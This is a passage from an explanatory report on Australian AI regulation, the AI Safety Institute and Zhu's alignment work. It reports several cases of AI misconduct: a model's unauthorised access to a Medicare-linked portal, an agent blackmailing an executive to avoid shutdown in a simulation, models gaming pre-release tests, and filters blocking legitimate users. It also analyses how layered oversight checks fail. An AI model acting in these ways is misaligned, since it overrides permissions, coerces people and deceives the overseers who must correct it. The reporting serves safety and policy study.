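The department's main argument for binding rules was that existing laws mostly regulate organisations that use AI, not those that build it, and tend to apply only after harm has occurred. An applicant rejected by an AI tool might be able to complain of discrimination, but the law might not have required the developer to test the tool before selling it. The department also cited a broad consensus in consultation responses that voluntary commitments were insufficient. The government proposed the binding rules on the day it published the voluntary standard, so it could not yet know how well the standard would work.

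The department described three ways to make the guardrails law:

- **Amend existing laws one sector at a time.** Businesses already know these laws and their regulators, but the gaps between sectors would remain and progress could be slow.
- **Pass a framework law with shared definitions.** This would be more consistent, but its provisions would take effect only where other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would enforce them with the powers they already had.
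- **Pass a single AI Act.** This could reach developers directly and create an independent regulator, at the risk of duplicating existing rules.

The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) favoured the AI Act. Per Capita also favoured it and wanted an AI Commissioner to enforce it. The consumer group CHOICE argued that mandatory guardrails were needed to protect consumers throughout the supply chain, and supported economy-wide laws.

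The Australian Information Industry Association was more cautious. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), it supported "clear, risk-based regulations" but wanted them to be flexible enough for the industry to innovate and grow. The association and CHOICE had both advised on the voluntary standard, but their agreement on good practice did not extend to how far the law should go.

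The department answered some of the practical objections. An AI Act could exempt products that other laws already regulate well, such as medical devices, and small businesses could keep less detailed records. Exemptions would reduce duplication, but regulators would have to agree on where each one ended. The department also wanted Australia's rules to resemble those overseas, since other countries develop most of the highly capable general-purpose models. Similar rules would make compliance cheaper, but would also mean following decisions made in larger markets.

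Zhu's CSIRO profile describes his contributions to government guidance without giving a view on whether it should be binding.

### The parliamentary committee and the November 2026 mandates

By October 2026 a joint parliamentary committee on AI was questioning executives of US AI companies. Walsh wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that the committee should have asked Jason Kwon of OpenAI harder questions. At a hearing two weeks later, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not given the committee such questions (Brookes 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). It is unclear whether Zhu or CSIRO gave evidence to the committee.

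By then the government had ordered a review of a security breach in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a law for "frontier" AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the companies would also have to assess risks and disclose their safety and security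 frameworks on an ongoing basis.

These mandates are much narrower than the 2024 proposals. Like the AI Act option, they would introduce an independent regulator. They also overlap with the 2024 proposals' requirements that developers of general-purpose models test for dangerous capabilities and disclose the training of the most powerful ones. But the duties announced in November apply to frontier companies, so the employer with the CV scanner would still have only voluntary guidance and the general law.

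Two Monash University academics welcomed the plan but thought it incomplete, according to a statement republished in The Australian Independent Media Network's *Monash experts* (2026). Chetan Arora, who works on requirements for AI agents, said news of the Medicare breach took about three months to reach the government and then went to a generic inbox. Mandatory reporting would help with that, but Arora argued that the agent also lacked a hard rule to stop when the portal denied it access, and called for a documented limit on what every agent may do without human approval. Zhu's group recommends similar controls for agents, though nothing in the announcement connects the two.

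Geoff Webb wanted the law to hold both the creators and the deployers of AI systems responsible for what the systems do. Arora's limits might prevent a breach, and the liability Webb wanted would give companies a reason to set such limits even where no regulator had specified them. As of 10 November the government had set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

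## The International AI Safety Report and work for the Australian AI Safety Institute

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Zhu comments on drafts as Australia's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel. He also works with the Australian AI Safety Institute, a new government body that tests advanced AI and has commissioned research from CSIRO.

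### Who writes the report and who advises

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists review early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to senior advisers such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider all the comments and use those they find appropriate. They and Bengio have full discretion over the content.

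More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the panel's members. The second edition lists 32 such countries and organisations, including China, the European Union and the United Nations but not the United States. Members give only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorse any policy. This probably makes it easier for countries with very different AI laws to take part. It also means that Australia's seat is not evidence of whether Australia, or Zhu, favours binding rules.

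### Zhu's seat and the 2026 findings

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Zhu as Australia's panel member on its web pages for three publications in the series: the *First key update* (October 2025), the *Second key update* (November 2025) and the *International AI safety report 2026*. Each page gives his title as "Research Director, Data61", although by late November he was the unit's acting head. The pages also list the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy as contributing Australian organisations.

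A main finding in 2026 was that pre-release tests of models had become less reliable. Models could more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploited loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release. This is a problem for the Voluntary AI Safety Standard's guardrail on testing, because passing a test is weaker evidence if the system behaves differently in use.

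The report also found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, but that most such efforts were still voluntary. The November update had found that companies put these frameworks into practice unevenly and that outsiders had trouble verifying them. It also found that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile against sophisticated attacks.

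Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not say which mistake is worse.

The second edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The first also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Much of Zhu's earlier work was on fairness, privacy and accountability in ordinary business systems, so the panel's subject was somewhat different from that of the pattern catalogue.

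Australia put Zhu forward as its expert on the panel, and he had a chance to correct the draft, but this doesn't show that any passage is his. The report credits the panel as a body, listing the nominating countries in the text and the members' names on its website. Dozens of other people and organisations also sent comments. Readers can't assume that the findings are Zhu's opinions either, because a disclaimer says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser. His CSIRO biography accurately says that he "contributes to" the report, but a reader could easily take this to mean that he is one of the writers.

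### How the Australian AI Safety Institute began

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, the same day the department published the second update. According to Digital Policy Alert, the institute was to monitor and test new AI technologies, advise on changes to the law, and coordinate the government's work on AI safety. The minister also promised that the institute would publish research for industry, academics and the public (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

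The institute was meant to start work in early 2026, but on 25 May the government was still setting it up, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026). The memorandum is with the UK AI Security Institute, which is older and much larger. The two governments aim to share what they learn about new capabilities and good ways to test AI systems, and to do joint research. Australia signed a similar agreement with Canada's institute the same month.

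By July the institute was running. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, described its work in a Sydney speech, *AI Safety Forum*, and acknowledged Zhu by name at the start. He said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. Its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, and its staff include people who have worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind.

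The institute has three goals:

- to analyse and test new AI models and applications
- to help regulators and agencies respond to the risks and harms of AI
- to shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests

Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the department and has no regulatory powers. Its *About us* page lists CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, as technical partners. The National AI Centre turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses. Australia also takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, which have covered how AI performs in different languages and whether agents leak data or can be used for fraud.

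Charlton's case for the institute is that governments should learn about AI failures while they are still confined to testing, because by the time the evidence is undeniable it may be too late to act. He described a stress test in which an AI agent, running a fictional company's email, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The agent blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton stressed that this was a deliberately engineered simulation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. Testing is a reasonable response to the evidence dilemma because it produces evidence without committing the government to a particular law, although the tests themselves are getting harder to trust.

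He also described two research projects. In one, the Gradient Institute is studying what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, even if each follows its own rules. In August, its report became the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). CSIRO leads the other project, which is on alignment.

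### Weatherall's criticism

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the institute "a critical step" but doubted that it was big enough. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) put its budget at $29.4 million over four years, or roughly $7.4 million a year. By her figures, Canada had allocated about $50 million over five years, or $10 million a year, and Singapore about $11 million a year. The UK had allocated around $460 million in its 2025 spending review, almost 16 times Australia's total.

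Weatherall also pointed out that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. The gap with Singapore and Canada is a more useful comparison, because their institutes do similar work and the Australian institute does not have to build the models it tests.

The institute can make up some of the difference by drawing on the UK's testing methods and CSIRO's researchers, though Data61 had lost many staff before the merger. These partners also have their own priorities and may not be free when the institute needs a model tested quickly.

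The review of the Medicare breach later asked the institute to consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Xinhua's report on the November mandates does not identify who would independently evaluate frontier models. If the institute has to do it, $7.4 million a year looks very small.

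Weatherall also complained about scope. She listed harms that Australians already face, including scams, voice cloning, apps that make fake nude images and chatbots that isolate teenagers. She wanted a legal duty of care for online services and action on digital exclusion, so that everyone can benefit from AI. Charlton's speech had partly anticipated this complaint. He distinguished frontier risks, his subject that day, from everyday harms, which he left mainly to existing regulators. Weatherall said Conroy planned to work on both. With so little money, time spent on one will tend to reduce the time available for the other.

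### CSIRO's study of scalable oversight

Charlton said that the alignment project would explore how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale, and that he expected results later in 2026. *Epistemic safety in scalable oversight*, a study the institute commissioned from CSIRO, came out in October. Scalable oversight means methods for reliably judging and guiding AI systems as they become more capable, and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief.

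The study examines both whether a system's answers are correct and what unintended influence they have on the overseer's beliefs. As a rough analogy, a house inspector may report honestly and correctly that a house meets the building code, and the buyer may still come away with a mistaken idea of what it will cost to heat.

An evaluation that only scores answers cannot detect this. The evaluator also has to find out what the overseer believed before and after the exchange, which is harder because people are not always good at reporting their own beliefs. The problem is likely to grow as systems improve, since someone who can't redo the work has to rely on the system's account of it.

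The institute commissioned the study from CSIRO, so evidence of Zhu's involvement has to come from elsewhere. In August he wrote that he and his colleagues were working with the institute on one aspect of alignment. The following month, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argued in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an oversight method can produce correct verdicts and still leave room for unwanted influence on the overseer. The commissioned study is on a similar subject, so the two probably come from the same line of research, although Zhu's authorship of the paper does not establish that he was an author of the study.

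### Zhu's August 2026 essay on alignment

Zhu set out his wider view in an essay for The Conversation, which CSIRO republished. He compares AI agents to genies in old stories, which grant wishes literally and in ways nobody wanted. He supports this with a few recent incidents in which agents went beyond what people intended, or safety filters blocked people with a legitimate purpose.

Zhu thinks giving agents more rules helps but cannot be enough, because nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find. Even a clear rule depends on the agent understanding when it applies. An agent that mistakes a real environment for a simulation may do damage while following its instructions faithfully.

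He then considers Bengio's proposal for Scientist AI, a powerful supervising system with no goals of its own that would estimate the likely consequences of an agent's plan before the agent acted. Zhu sees an advantage in this because a bad step is much easier to spot in a written plan than to imagine beforehand. But the supervisor can also be wrong, and he concludes that alignment "cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy".

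CSIRO instead proposes treating AI supervisors as components that may fail, and combining them with software rules, cybersecurity controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval of critical steps. This extends the system-level approach that Zhu's group had taken since 2022.

How well this works depends on how often the checks miss the same actions. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents attempt 10,000 harmful actions and each of three checks misses 10 per cent of them. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss an action is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, so about 10 actions get through. If all three miss the same 10 per cent, 1,000 get through, as many as with a single check.

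Real checks would probably fall in between. The table assumes that the three checks share some misses and that their other misses are independent.

| Share of each check's misses common to all three | Harmful actions that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One tenth | About 107 |
| Half | About 501 |
| All | 1,000 |

If the checks have even one tenth of their misses in common, about ten times as many harmful actions get through as when they have none in common. Reducing the misses they don't share would barely help, so an organisation would do better to add a check that fails for different reasons.

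Three AI supervisors might therefore protect people much less than three independent ones would. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for alignment research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. Zhu's list is better than three AI supervisors because it includes safeguards, such as a spending cap or an access control, that do not depend on a model's judgement. Human approval may not be independent, because a person who knows only what the AI supervisor has reported can make the same mistake it does. This is a practical reason to study how AI systems influence their overseers' beliefs.

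More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the three independently blocked 5 per cent of harmless actions, together they would block about 14 per cent. Zhu's example of filters that stopped legitimate users shows that this problem is real, but the essay doesn't discuss how to balance it against safety. The problem is smaller for reversible actions, because an organisation can let more of them through and undo the mistakes.

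Zhu's last argument in the essay is that organisations and countries may need to govern the supervising systems themselves "instead of leaving them to an overseas AI provider". He says little about why. One plausible reason is that a foreign company could change or withdraw the service. Another is that its idea of acceptable risk might differ from that of the country where the harm occurs. Charlton had made a related point in July, when he called for more "sovereign capability" to understand and test AI systems.

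The cost of this depends on what control means. Building a supervisor as capable as the models it watches would take far more than the institute's budget. Australia could instead run a foreign or open model on its own computers, set the rules itself and keep the power to stop an agent. That would be much cheaper and would address the worry about a provider withdrawing its service. But the supervisor might then have some of the same training data and blind spots as the agents it supervises.
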